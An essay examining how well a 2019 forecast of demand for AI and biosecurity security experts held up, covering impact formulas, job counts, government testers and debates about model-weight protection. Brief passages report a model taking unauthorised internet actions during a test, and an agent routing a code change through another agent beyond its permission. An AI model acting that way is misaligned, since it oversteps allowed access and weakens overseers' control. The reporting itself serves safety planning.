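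Jobs rarely stay empty forever, and the formula can account for this if q is the share of the newcomer's tenure during which someone else would have held the job. If a company would have needed a year to find someone else and the newcomer stays for five, q is 0.8, because another person would have held the job for four of those years. But if Karnofsky is right that security takes years to build, the first year could be worth much more than the others, and counting all five years equally would understate what the newcomer added.

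The formula also leaves out what the displaced person does next. A security expert who loses one job to a newcomer usually takes another, and may do some good there. If that good were worth 0.3V on average, the newcomer's total in the 0.28V example would rise by 0.8 × 0.3V, to 0.52V. In a profession with a shortage, the displaced expert probably fills a gap somewhere else, but filling one at a bank or a supermarket may do very little to prevent a global catastrophe.

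A talented software engineer who moves into security might otherwise have worked on AI safety research or earned money to donate, and anyone comparing careers has to subtract the value of that alternative. A large number of newcomers would also tend to hold down pay, which might lead some others to leave the profession or never enter it.

No one has measured q for these jobs, but it must vary widely. Open Philanthropy's position had been vacant for 16 months when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote, so a suitable candidate would have displaced nobody in that time. An investigator's job at OpenAI in 2026, with a salary of up to $500,000, is likely to attract another qualified applicant fairly soon. A newcomer is hardest to replace at small organisations with unusual needs and modest budgets, though these also have the fewest security jobs (the number of jobs is a separate part of the 2019 forecast).

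### Are motivated people better at the job?

Zabel and Muehlhauser imagined two candidates with similar talent and experience, only one of whom was already interested in reducing catastrophic risk. They suggested several ways the interested candidate might be especially helpful, but nobody appears to have tested these suggestions by comparing the work of the two kinds of employee.

For both AI and biology, it was suggested that the motivated candidate might focus more on defending against states. This argument is now much weaker for the large AI companies. Huxiu reports that Anthropic has advertised for a threat-intelligence engineer with knowledge of state hacking groups, and a former intelligence officer will usually know more about foreign spies than an effective altruist who trained at a technology company. A think tank that can't afford a former intelligence officer might still benefit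 from hiring the effective altruist.

The motivated candidate might also pay more attention to problems peculiar to advanced AI, which seems more plausible. For instance, a security officer who follows research on AI risk would quickly see why a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave may need better protection than the public product. The best evidence is the preference that employers expressed to 80,000 Hours. However, 80,000 Hours is a charity that finds jobs for altruistic people, which may have influenced what employers said, and their preference doesn't show that such hires did better work. For biological risks, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought such people might work more with academics and think tanks, but so few dedicated security posts are known in biosecurity that there is almost no evidence for judging this.

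They also expected the motivated candidate to be more familiar with certain habits of reasoning, such as making explicit predictions, checking whether events judged 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, estimating how much risk a measure removes for its cost, and allowing for the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each release something dangerous, the one who most underestimates the danger may release it even if the others would not. Security staff could consider this when deciding who should have access to a hazardous finding. But the post gave no evidence that effective altruists were better than other security experts at any of this, and many security professionals estimate risks for a living.

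Zabel and Muehlhauser had better reason to expect that motivated people would find the jobs more attractive. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to accept less prestige and an unclear job title. One reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday. Jeffrey Ladish, who gave feedback on the post, worked on Anthropic's security team. These cases show that people with such concerns go into security, but not that many would later turn down Google's salary to work for a small charity.

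Newcomers to the field could also help without taking one of the jobs. The post suggested that if more people concerned about catastrophic risk entered the field, Open Philanthropy would probably gain trusted advisers who understood its situation and could help it assess other people's talent and fit. That would have eased one of the main difficulties in its search. AI companies also have reason to be careful about applicants. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. A recommendation from somebody who has known the applicant for years offers some protection against this, but it can't replace proper vetting, since a spy can also join a movement. An employer might also reasonably ask whether an applicant strongly committed to a cause would always keep the company's secrets.

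The boldest claim was that security staff could influence more than security. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that a member of a leading AI project's security team could improve the project as a whole, for example by pressing it to work on preventing accidents as well as misuse. Karnofsky argued similarly that the more employers wanted security staff, the more influence and credibility those staff would have.

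The available evidence gives this limited support. Huxiu reports that security teams have no veto and find it hard to restrain executives. Ma reports that Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security professional warns an executive about a suspicious relationship, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. If security staff struggle to be heard on espionage, which is their own subject, they may find it harder still to change how a company tests its models. Their best leverage is the threat to leave, which weakens as the company gets better at replacing them.

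## How many jobs were forecast, and how many exist?

Some people had advised against security careers before the 2019 post, and a reader asked in the comments why. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he remembered, they mainly questioned how many high-impact security roles there would be in the next couple of decades. He thought there would probably be fewer than in AI policy, but still a substantial number. He added that few people worried about global catastrophes and few of those would suit security work, so the need might go unmet even if many of the suitable ones took it up.

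In the post itself, Zabel and Muehlhauser gave numbers:

- In 2019 there was probably demand for about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise and experience, mostly in AI.
- In ten years there would more likely than not be demand for more than 25 security experts in roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk.
- Demand for more than 75 in ten years was at least "plausible", if projects to build transformative AI grew and cyberattacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

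The first estimate is very wide, considering that the authors worked for a funder with grantees in both AI and biosecurity. Its width also makes the second estimate hard to interpret. To pass 25 by 2029, demand had to grow by only about 5% a year if it was already 15, but by about 24% a year if it was 3.

Growth to 25 jobs would have meant between 10 and 22 extra jobs in a decade, too few to justify encouraging hundreds of people to retrain. This helps explain why the authors so strongly emphasized that people could fall back on ordinary security work.

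### What counts as one of these jobs?

The post doesn't say what counts as a role focused on reducing catastrophic risk. The criterion might be the employer's mission, the purpose of the job or the motives of the person doing it. Suppose a former FBI agent looks for spies at OpenAI and has never thought about human extinction. That person helps prevent the theft of a powerful model, which was the authors' first worry, but isn't the kind of newcomer they hoped to recruit.

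The highest forecast, demand for more than 75 experts, was conditional on growth in AI projects and in attacks on them. This condition makes sense only if the forecast included at least some of the AI companies' own security staff, because companies hire them when they grow or come under attack. But the forecast can't have included every security job at a company that develops AI, since Google alone had far more than 15 in 2019.

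Demand also differs from the number of people employed, because it includes unfilled jobs. Open Philanthropy's vacancy in June 2019, for example, added one to demand but not to employment. Demand also depends on salary, since an employer may want an expert at one salary but not at a higher one. It therefore has no single value, even when everyone agrees on the definition.

The deadline is slightly ambiguous too. In their summary, Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted dozens of roles "within 10 years", but their detailed forecast is for demand "in 10 years". The first wording comes true as soon as demand reaches the threshold, while the second requires demand to still be that high in June 2029.

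### How many people work on AI security?

The most useful count is in Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, published between November 2025 and February 2026. Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described the research as relatively shallow and the opinions as personal. It lists five problems that Chaver considered important and neglected. About 120 people had significantly advanced work on these problems with existential risk in mind, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time.

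To get these figures, Chaver listed organisations and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects:

| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---:|
| Keeping model weights and algorithms from thieves | 30–40 |
| Protecting training data and AI development from sabotage | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use powerful models and chips | 2–10 |
| Verifying what data centres are doing | 20–30 |
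| Using AI workers safely when nobody can be sure of their loyalty | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping AI systems that operate without permission | 1–5 |
| Total | 88–150 |

(The first two rows together make up one of the five problems.)

The midpoint of the total range is 119, which is close to the estimate of about 120. The ranges are wide, and Chaver thought the list probably left out some independent and unpublished research.

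These figures can't include everyone on the AI companies' security teams. Anthropic and OpenAI made 23 counterintelligence hires in 2025 alone, so 30 to 40 people could hardly cover everyone who protects model weights. Chaver calls a security job at a leading AI company the most direct way to work on the shortlist, but much of that work is secret or routine and would be hard to count as a significant advance.

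However, some of the people in the table are not security experts in the 2019 sense. Think tanks such as RAND propose standards and explain them to governments, and some of their researchers are primarily policy specialists. Chaver considers this standards work the most mature part of the field. To exceed 25, security experts would have to make up at least 63% of the total if the true figure is 40 full-time equivalents, or at least 42% if it is 60.

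Chaver wanted more people to enter the field, and a small estimate supports that case, so any resulting bias would make the 2019 forecast look less accurate than it was. A more serious problem is that the forecasters' employer could help make their forecast come true. Under its new name, it offers grants for people moving into AI security and for new organisations that might employ them. It also runs Navigators, an incubator for people who want to lead such projects. Jobs that exist because of this money are real, but they are weaker evidence that anyone else came to share the funder's concern.

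Philanthropic money matters especially outside the AI companies. Chaver found that think tanks often proposed security measures that no organisation existed to build. A start-up might build some of them, but the protection customers will pay for now can fall far short of SL5. So plenty of necessary work may have no vacancies.

The last two rows of the table, on dangers from AI systems themselves, add up to 6 to 20 people. Chaver thought these problems were highly unlikely to attract anyone outside the AI safety community. The total might not have reached 25 if it included only jobs that nobody would do except people worried about catastrophic AI. But that would be an odd test of the 2019 forecast, because the post was mostly about theft by humans.

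### What job adverts add

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' job board listed 825 opportunities, of which 91 (11%) were "infosec-related", ranging from junior to senior posts. This count includes openings, a part of demand that a survey of people already in work would miss, but excludes filled jobs.

More than 25 of these adverts would qualify if at least 29% were for work on catastrophic risk. About 84% would have to qualify for the total to pass 75 on adverts alone. The 29% figure is easy to believe for a charity that selects jobs for their effect on the world's most pressing problems. The 84% figure is doubtful because "infosec-related" is a loose category, and a junior job may be useful mainly as preparation for a better one.

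Listings on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* show how loose such categories can be. One closely matches the 2019 post's description. An organisation called Security Level 5 is hiring someone in the San Francisco Bay Area to design data centres that can withstand attacks by states, test their defences and work on standards with AI companies and governments. The related listings include a PhD fellowship on the inner workings of language models and several engineering jobs at Carnegie Mellon University. These may suit someone worried about AI, but many would not have counted as security posts in 2019.

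### Security teams at the AI companies

The AI companies probably account for most of the growth, but they publish little about the size of their security teams. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024), Anthropic reported that around 8% of its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas" and predicted that the share would rise. At a company of 500 people, 8% would be 40, already more than Zabel and Muehlhauser's first threshold, but "security-adjacent" probably includes people who aren't security experts.

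Anthropic's security team set priorities using the policy's threat models, which concern catastrophic risks, so the purpose of this work was unusually clear. At that stage, the team aimed to keep model weights from criminals and other attackers without state backing. One of its main measures was to give employees only temporary access, which more than one person had to approve. Building such a system reasonably counts as a job focused on catastrophic risk, even for someone who applied for the salary.

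The Stack later reported that Anthropic was hiring widely across security, including for incident response and cloud security, and had recruited Netflix's former security chief to lead the work. Anthropic also advertised for a *Head of Security Risk*, whose duties would include building a team of four to six risk engineers. With its manager, that team alone would be larger than the low end of the 2019 estimate for the whole world.

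Revelio Labs' counterintelligence figures, which total 87 hires at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2024 and late 2026, give a firmer minimum. Some of those people may have left, and a few may have had little to do with protecting models, but the count excludes all other security jobs.

A much larger number needs more caution because it counts temporary reassignments. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, because its models had become more attractive to thieves and its staff were using far more autonomous AI agents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also switched to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their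 old work.

The company evidently wanted a lot of security work done quickly, but it got much of it from engineers it already employed, so the work does not amount to demand for another 150 security experts. With guidance, a good engineer can cut off unnecessary access and retire old systems.

Demand of this kind also depends on companies keeping their models closed. Most leading Chinese models are open, and their developers do not protect the weights, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, part of a Coefficient Giving series. A developer that has released its weights has no reason to hire people to guard them. It may still need staff to protect customers' data and unreleased models, but if more companies develop AI, that will not necessarily create more of the jobs that were forecast.

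### Scoring the forecast

| Definition | What it counts | Estimate | More than 25? | More than 75? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Narrow | Full-time equivalents on Chaver's five problems | 40–60 | Probably | No |
| Middle | Jobs protecting leading AI companies, whatever the worker's motives | At least 87 hires, in counterintelligence alone | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Broad | Contributors to all the AI security work on Chaver's longer list | About 780–990 | Yes | Yes |

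The middle definition is probably closest to what Zabel and Muehlhauser meant, given the condition they attached to their highest figure. It includes people regardless of their motives but excludes most of the security profession. Counting other security staff at these companies, such as those who harden servers, would raise the total further.

The broad definition counts too many people. Chaver's longer list includes 120 to 150 people who work on securing AI-written code and 150 to 200 who work on things such as watermarks for AI-generated content. This work can be valuable without having much to do with a global catastrophe. The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows counts some people twice.

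So demand has probably passed the lower threshold more than two and a half years early, and has passed the higher one unless the definition is narrow. The condition for the higher figure has also come true, since AI companies have grown enormously and attackers have become more capable. If the forecast was wrong, it underestimated the number of jobs.

The forecasts deserve only partial credit for accuracy because neither set an upper limit on the number of jobs. Either 26 jobs or 2,600 would have fulfilled the main forecast. "More likely than not" can mean anything from 51% to near certainty, and "plausible" has no agreed probability. Someone deciding in 2019 whether to retrain would have learned that the field was likely to grow, but not whether it would have room for 30 people or several hundred.

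The people who doubted there would be enough roles seem to have been wrong about AI, but they were closer to the truth about biosecurity, where dedicated security posts are still hard to find. They had also asked specifically about high-impact roles, and a job that dozens of former intelligence officers could fill may not be high-impact for a newcomer, however important the work is.

### Governments as employers

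Zabel and Muehlhauser saw government mainly as a place to train. They thought it was only "maybe" a good one, because junior government jobs might offer less flexibility and worse mentoring. A security clearance could partly make up for this by giving access to classified knowledge about how to resist state hackers.

By 2026 governments had their own jobs in AI security. 80,000 Hours recommends the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to people who want to work on policies that push companies to protect their models better, and lists the UK AI Security Institute as an employer for people who want to prevent AI systems from getting around human control. Governments also need people who can judge how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are before its release and check whether companies and other countries are keeping to agreements about AI.

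US CAISI and UK AISI have both tested Anthropic's safeguards. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says governments have deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and that combining this with knowledge of machine learning helps find weaknesses. This work is similar to the 2019 job description, except that the expert examines a company's defences from outside.

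The testers need protection as well. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a hardened, isolated environment, normally with no internet access. It also asked them to have the model try to break out under close supervision before a test, and to monitor what it does during the test.

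Somebody has to build these environments and respond when a monitor raises an alarm. Government institutes and independent testing groups therefore have security work that the 2019 post did not predict. This work could grow quickly, because a single evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

Even so, government roles pay less and make up only a small fraction of the field, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives no number. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reports that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government. That figure covers AI researchers, not security experts, but it suggests that the two institutes would have trouble finding anyone who knew both AI and security.

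According to 80,000 Hours, the US government's "haphazard" response to problems with Claude Fable made it more urgent for security experts to apply. This is an argument about need, but the number of posts depends on budgets. Agencies such as the NSA also employ many people who protect American companies from foreign hackers, and some of them now work on AI. Whether they count depends on how the jobs are defined, since their employer's purpose is national security. Including them could only raise the total, so leaving them out does not favour the forecast.

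### Could demand fall before June 2029?

On the narrow definition, demand would have to drop by between 38% and 58% to fall back to 25. AI could cause such a drop by doing the work itself. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, describes how this has started there. An AI system now does the security team's job of reviewing the designs of new projects for weaknesses. This has saved the team responsible most of its time, and colleagues can now approve their own projects if the system rates them low-risk.

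AI is also increasing the amount of code to review. It writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and the average engineer delivers eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. If security work grew in proportion, automation would have to remove seven-eighths of the human effort per piece of code to keep total effort constant. Security work may grow more slowly than that, because a change to a web page's layout takes less checking than a change to the system that holds model weights. But saving most of one team's time on one task is still far less than a seven-eighths cut across all security work.

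The automation created some of the new work. Clinton gives the example of an AI agent that investigated faults and had no permission to change code. After an upgrade to its underlying model, it asked another agent that could write code to make the repair. A human reviewer caught the request, and the company learned to restrict which other agents an agent can contact. Anthropic now treats its agents as a new type of insider threat and watches them for signs that they are acting against instructions.

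## Does better security help whatever one believes about AI?

People disagree about which dangers AI poses, and some of them must be wrong, so a security expert could spend years preparing for a danger that never arrives. Supporters of these careers have increasingly replied that preventing the theft of powerful AI helps almost regardless of who is right.

### From a hint to an argument

Zabel and Muehlhauser did not make this argument in 2019. They cited a view about theft that was common among people who had studied AI strategy. Those people already took transformative AI seriously, so their agreement is little evidence that security would be worthwhile on other views about AI.

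Wiblin came closer that October in his interview with Schneier, which he and Harris published. He said that even if the AI and biological scenarios didn't "pan out", security offered plenty of other opportunities to have an impact. This claim is about skills, since someone who has learned to protect an AI company could protect a hospital instead. It doesn't follow that protecting the AI company is good on every view of AI.

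In January 2023 Bloomfield described security as a "safe option" among technology careers, because security staff may be less likely to do harm. Even when it is unclear whether an organisation does any good, a breach often hurts outsiders, such as customers who trusted it with private information. This argument is convincing for most businesses, but less so for an AI company, whose own product may endanger outsiders.

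Karnofsky made the full argument later that year, in an interview that 80,000 Hours excerpted. He said there was "almost no story of the future going well" that did not require keeping someone evil from stealing the AI's weights. He mentioned people who feared that AI would pursue its own goals, others who feared that someone would use it to develop weapons, and others with more esoteric concerns, such as the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. All of them would be worse off if a state with bad values could steal a system and retrain it, because the state could undo the developer's precautions.

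Karnofsky wanted "the people with good values" to control more of the powerful systems and use them to enforce law and order. So someone who doubts that the owners have better values than the thieves, or who thinks nobody should have that much control, has less reason to agree with him.

Later versions of the argument cover more than theft. Chaver thinks that much security work would help against rogue AI, hostile states and terrorists alike, and that it depends less on how AI systems are built than some other safety research does. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours says that most of the worst outcomes from AI are "downstream of security failures". Its examples include an AI that subverts the systems monitoring it and a major power that sets off an arms race with a secret training run. If a secret training run counts as a security failure, the claim is nearly true by definition, since most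 disasters involve somebody doing something others would have forbidden. Karnofsky's narrower claim about theft is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

### The Terminator and the iPhone

Schneier is a good test of the argument because he accepted the career advice but rejected the premise about future AI. He wanted people to join the field "not because you're worried about the Terminator, but because you're worried about the iPhone". In the 2019 interview he read out a passage from his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which he called fear of AI "more a mirror of our own society than a harbinger of the future". He wrote that most of the dangers of driverless cars already existed in internet-connected cars with drivers, and most of those of robot soldiers already existed in autonomous weapons.

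He compared security to a door lock, which people buy only to avoid being burgled, and thought solving today's problems would help with tomorrow's.

Wiblin objected that the stakes would rise as AI systems took on more work. Schneier agreed that a difference in degree eventually becomes a difference in kind, but said that nobody knew when. He also named "model stealing" as an existing problem. His view of theft therefore differed from the 2019 post's more on how bad it might become than on what could go wrong.

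Schneier has since taken AI more seriously, but he still does not accept the premise he rejected. In late May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within days, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction, but did think it deserved as much effort as future pandemics. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

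In 2025 Schneier endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes him as calling it a sober book about "very real risks" whose arguments both sceptics and believers need to understand. He could recommend it for that reason without accepting its conclusion. By May 2026 the near-term problem he had worried about was happening. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI*, Schneier (2026) described a "deluge" of software flaws that AI models were finding and exploiting, and expected similar trouble in other systems of rules.

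Someone could have followed Schneier's advice without deciding whether AI might cause extinction, which supports Wiblin's claim about skills. But Schneier's recruits would mostly have worked to secure phones, cars and voting machines, while Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted theirs to protect a few AI companies and research groups.

Experience with present problems may also carry over less well than Schneier suggested. A commenter on Bloomfield's review had talked to the head of security at a large technology company about the damage the world could suffer if an AI start-up's technology leaked. The security chief recommended, among other things, that AI companies buy cyber insurance, which would compensate only the company. The commenter thought the security chief was unused to considering risks beyond the company's own success and survival, rather than callous. Such a person would know how to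 protect a model but might need persuading that it was worth protecting from a foreign state.

### Could security unite people who disagree?

In another interview from the 80,000 Hours compilation, Wiblin suggested that security could attract a broad political coalition. National security officials don't want dangerous technology to reach terrorists or rival states. People worried about extinction agree, and he guessed that most others would be neutral at worst. Together, these groups might support requiring extremely high security at the leading AI companies. His guest, Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy at DeepMind and the White House, thought this was "totally right".

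A 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, gives the idea some support. They asked experts from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations about 50 things that companies trying to build AGI might do. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 responded, and none disagreed that the companies should share security information with one another.

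But the respondents supported almost every practice on the list. On average, only 4.6% disagreed with a given practice, and nobody disagreed with six other practices, including safety restrictions on how people use a model. Schuett and colleagues also chose respondents for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the survey is weak evidence about the people a coalition would have to win over.

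Even in this sympathetic group, 13.7% disagreed with a rule against "unsafe open-sourcing", which is seven people if everyone answered. Opposition to releasing dangerous models openly is one of the main reasons to guard weights, so this is a small sign that the coalition might split over open releases. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* might have been a better test, because it asked how people would feel about funding each of 53 goals. In late 2022, 107 of 229 people responded, but the public announcement contains no results, and Rethink Priorities attached conditions to sharing the separate report.

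Stricter requirements would probably also have less support. Karnofsky thought that a government licensing AI developers should at least set minimum security standards. He added that governments should "arguably" treat all AI models as top-secret information, which would mean keeping them on networks cut off from the internet.

The strict version would be hard on people the coalition needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang point out that at most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They think removing these researchers would drive talent abroad and make the United States less competitive. A national security official who supports better security to keep America ahead may therefore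 oppose the strictest measures for the same reason.

### What security does about each worry

| Worry | How security could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals nobody intended | Keeps careless groups from running a stolen system, and helps confine the system itself | People may trust the confinement too much |
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Keeps them from getting a model and removing its safeguards | Defenders may have to wait for useful tools |
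| International races | Gives the leader time for safety work, and makes agreements easier to check | A rival that can't spy may assume the worst, or attack |
| Concentration of power | Keeps would-be tyrants from stealing or secretly altering a model | A few owners keep the strongest systems to themselves |
| Loss of openness | Protects models from tampering before their release | Outsiders can't study the best models, and companies can hide more |

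The case is strongest for misuse, because hardly anyone wants terrorists to have a model that can help them make a weapon. People do disagree about which models are that dangerous.

The case for security is more complicated when the concern is misaligned AI. Chaver lists an objection that a superintelligent AI would get around any protection, so people should concentrate on making its goals safe. This may be right in the long run. But Chaver thinks security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has worked out how to make its goals safe, when the systems might still be weak enough to confine.

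Wiblin also raised the danger that better security would give developers false comfort. In the exchange that 80,000 Hours reprinted, Karnofsky replied that if a company had many excellent security people all warning that the model wasn't safe, everyone would feel less secure than they did in the existing confusion. That is a good answer if the security staff give honest warnings and the executives listen, but executives don't always listen.

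### Would a rival attack what it cannot steal?

Chaver mentions, without elaborating, that better security might increase the risk of a pre-emptive strike. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how this could happen. The only country with superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, the others would suffer too. So they expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems likely to get that far. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

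The standoff depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defences, which might have tempted a side that believed it could survive retaliation to strike first. They agreed to limit such defences in 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their largest data centres. They also oppose any attempt to make AI companies secure against superpowers, which they think would fail, damage the companies and make escalation more likely.

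They rank hostile acts by severity. The mildest is spying on a developer's messages and devices. Next come stealing model weights and secretly sabotaging training runs, then openly destructive cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres or their power supplies, and finally wider hostilities. If better security rules out the covert acts, a frightened government has only the more violent ones left.

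Spying can also reassure a government. A state that learns its rival is nowhere near transformative AI has less reason to cut corners on safety. Its spies may also notice if the rival breaks a treaty. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out in 2022, but still expected better security to do more good than harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their model weights from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak a model on principle, and they want governments to help companies vet staff. They think publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be far more dangerous than a superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use it to make a bioweapon.

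Their target is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, close to outside estimates of the leading companies' security in 2026. Their view implies that the next improvements would bring smaller benefits and some new risks, while 80,000 Hours and others see those improvements as urgent.

But it would be hard to stop at that level. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging service Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. A company that left such a flaw open to reassure China could not keep criminals from using it. As AI makes criminals more capable, a company must also keep improving its defences just to hold them off.

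Deterrence also requires only that rivals know roughly what the project is doing and be able to disable it. They don't need to be able to copy the model, and stealing it would give them a powerful system of their own, which could speed up the race. Inspections could provide this information more openly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend them so that governments don't have to rely on espionage alone, although much of the technology for checking data centres is immature.

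They say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long. The threat of sabotage would therefore remain even if weights were better protected. But a standoff that relies on missiles is more dangerous than one that relies on hacking, so the objection still has some force against the most ambitious security plans.

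### When the developer is the danger

A person who thinks the leading AI company is reckless may see no point in protecting its lead. Whether that follows depends on what a theft would change. Let a be the chance that the company causes a catastrophe with its model, and b the chance that a thief causes one with a stolen copy. If these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after a theft is:

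1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If, to use invented numbers, the company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the thief has a 5% chance, theft raises the total risk from 20% to 24%. The risk rises even though the thief is more careful, because two groups could now cause a disaster. Theft would make the world safer only if it also made the company careful enough to reduce its own risk to below about 16%. The 2019 post gave reasons to expect the opposite, since a company that fears theft may rush.

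Security can also affect the company's behaviour in a way the formula leaves out, because a lead is worth more to a company that can keep it. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that such a company would use its lead to do safety checks. But the company and its competitors might instead spend more on getting ahead, which would intensify the race between them. Which effect is larger probably depends on who runs the companies, and there is no good evidence either way.

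The formula also treats a catastrophe as something an owner does with the model. For people who fear concentrated power, sole control of the strongest AI by one company or government may already be most of the catastrophe. A theft could then help by creating a competitor. 80,000 Hours concedes part of this, saying that whoever controls a secure, well-behaved AI could use it to seize power globally. It looks to regulation and international agreements to prevent that.

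Theft is still a poor way to spread power, because the thief most likely to succeed is a state intelligence agency, and most people would have no more control after it got a copy. Some security measures also limit a model's owners. A rule that no single person can copy or alter a model makes it hard for a power-hungry executive to do so, as long as executives can't bypass it. The same rule makes it harder to give a model what 80,000 Hours calls "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve one person's interests. This protection is much less reassuring if the security team reports only to that executive.

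Tighter security gives companies a respectable reason to tell the public less. People outside Anthropic first learned about Claude Mythos Preview because of a mistake in its publishing system, and a more secure company would have kept the secret. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argued that a company's internal judgment should not be the only control on a technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws. They objected to the company alone deciding who may use the model, and public authorities could take over that decision without weakening the protection of the weights. But good security does increase the company's power to decide, because it can control who uses its model only while nobody else has a copy.

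The obvious remedy is to let trusted outsiders inspect what the company keeps from everyone else. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% of respondents agreed that AI companies should have outside auditors examine their models, so the people who want better security mostly want scrutiny too. Security workers also have some influence through their choice of employer. In 2019 Schneier advised people to "find an organization you believe in", and a company that wants strong security without outside inspection would be harder to believe in.

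Supporters of open weights disagree more fundamentally. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, they believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers, and that releasing models is therefore safe even if rivals and criminals use them. Some also argue that controls on AI chips would concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this view, calling it neither credible nor coherent as a matter of national security, so a supporter would no doubt make the case better.

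The dispute depends largely on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, which was still unclear in 2026. If it does, guarding weights mostly keeps good tools from people who could use them, such as the maintainers of small software projects. If it doesn't, releasing a dangerous model can't be undone, because every copy would have to be found and deleted. A developer can still release a closed model later, which is a good reason to protect the most capable models while the question remains unsettled, though the delay hurts defenders.

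Even people who favour open release need security to keep the training data and finished weights free of tampering, since anyone who downloads a model with a hidden backdoor gets the backdoor too. Protecting a model's integrity therefore has wider support than keeping the model secret, but not everyone's, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to remain able to corrupt one another's most threatening projects.

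### Good on most views

Whether better security helps depends on what one believes about AI. Someone can coherently want AI projects to stay vulnerable to superpowers, or want developers to give away their model weights, and both positions have serious defenders.

The weaker claim, that security is good on most views, holds up well for measures that keep out criminals, catch dishonest insiders and prevent tampering. It is less certain for an all-out effort to keep secrets from the most capable states, which could bring greater benefits but also a greater risk of escalation. The claim also depends on the employer, because a security expert helps an organisation do whatever it was going to do.

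Security work can be worthwhile on most views about AI without being the best choice on any of them. Someone confident that misaligned AI is the main danger, for example, might do more good by working directly on alignment. The argument is most useful to people who are unsure which danger matters most and who have some choice about whose information they protect.

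## Was retraining in security a good bet for the individual?

In their 2019 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser said that someone who learned security but never found a job related to catastrophic risk would still have a lucrative profession and intellectually engaging work. The competition for staff that had hindered Open Philanthropy's search would help newcomers. 80,000 Hours made much the same point in 2023, describing the career as having "limited personal downsides".

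The authors still thought the switch was risky for some people. They suggested it mainly to people who already had a technical background, could train fairly quickly and might want to work in security even without a link to catastrophic risk. Candidates also needed to be discreet and comfortable doing confidential work for long periods. The authors advised against switching for anyone who could not accept the risk of a couple of years without a directly relevant job.

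The fallback of an ordinary security job protects a person's income better than it protects the good they do. Bloomfield put the median salary of US security analysts at over $100,000 in 2021 and pointed out that well-paid staff can donate. But someone who leaves useful work, never gets a direct role and ends up securing a supermarket's payment system may do less good than before, unless they give away a good part of their pay.

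Ordinary security work can also be less satisfying than the post implied. Many organisations employ security staff mainly to comply with regulations and standards, and Bloomfield says it is not uncommon for them to realise they are making very little difference.

### What odds would justify the switch?

Let D be the good a person would do in a direct role, F the good they would do in ordinary security work, and A the good they would do in their best alternative career. If p is the chance of getting a direct role, the switch does more good on average when:

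pD + (1 − p)F > A, or p > (A − F) ÷ (D − F)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let D = 10, F = 1 and A = 3. The switch then pays if the chance of a direct role is above 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. The answer depends heavily on who is switching:

| Illustrative case | D | F | A | Chance needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting example | 10 | 1 | 3 | 22% |
| Donates much of an ordinary security salary | 10 | 2 | 3 | 13% |
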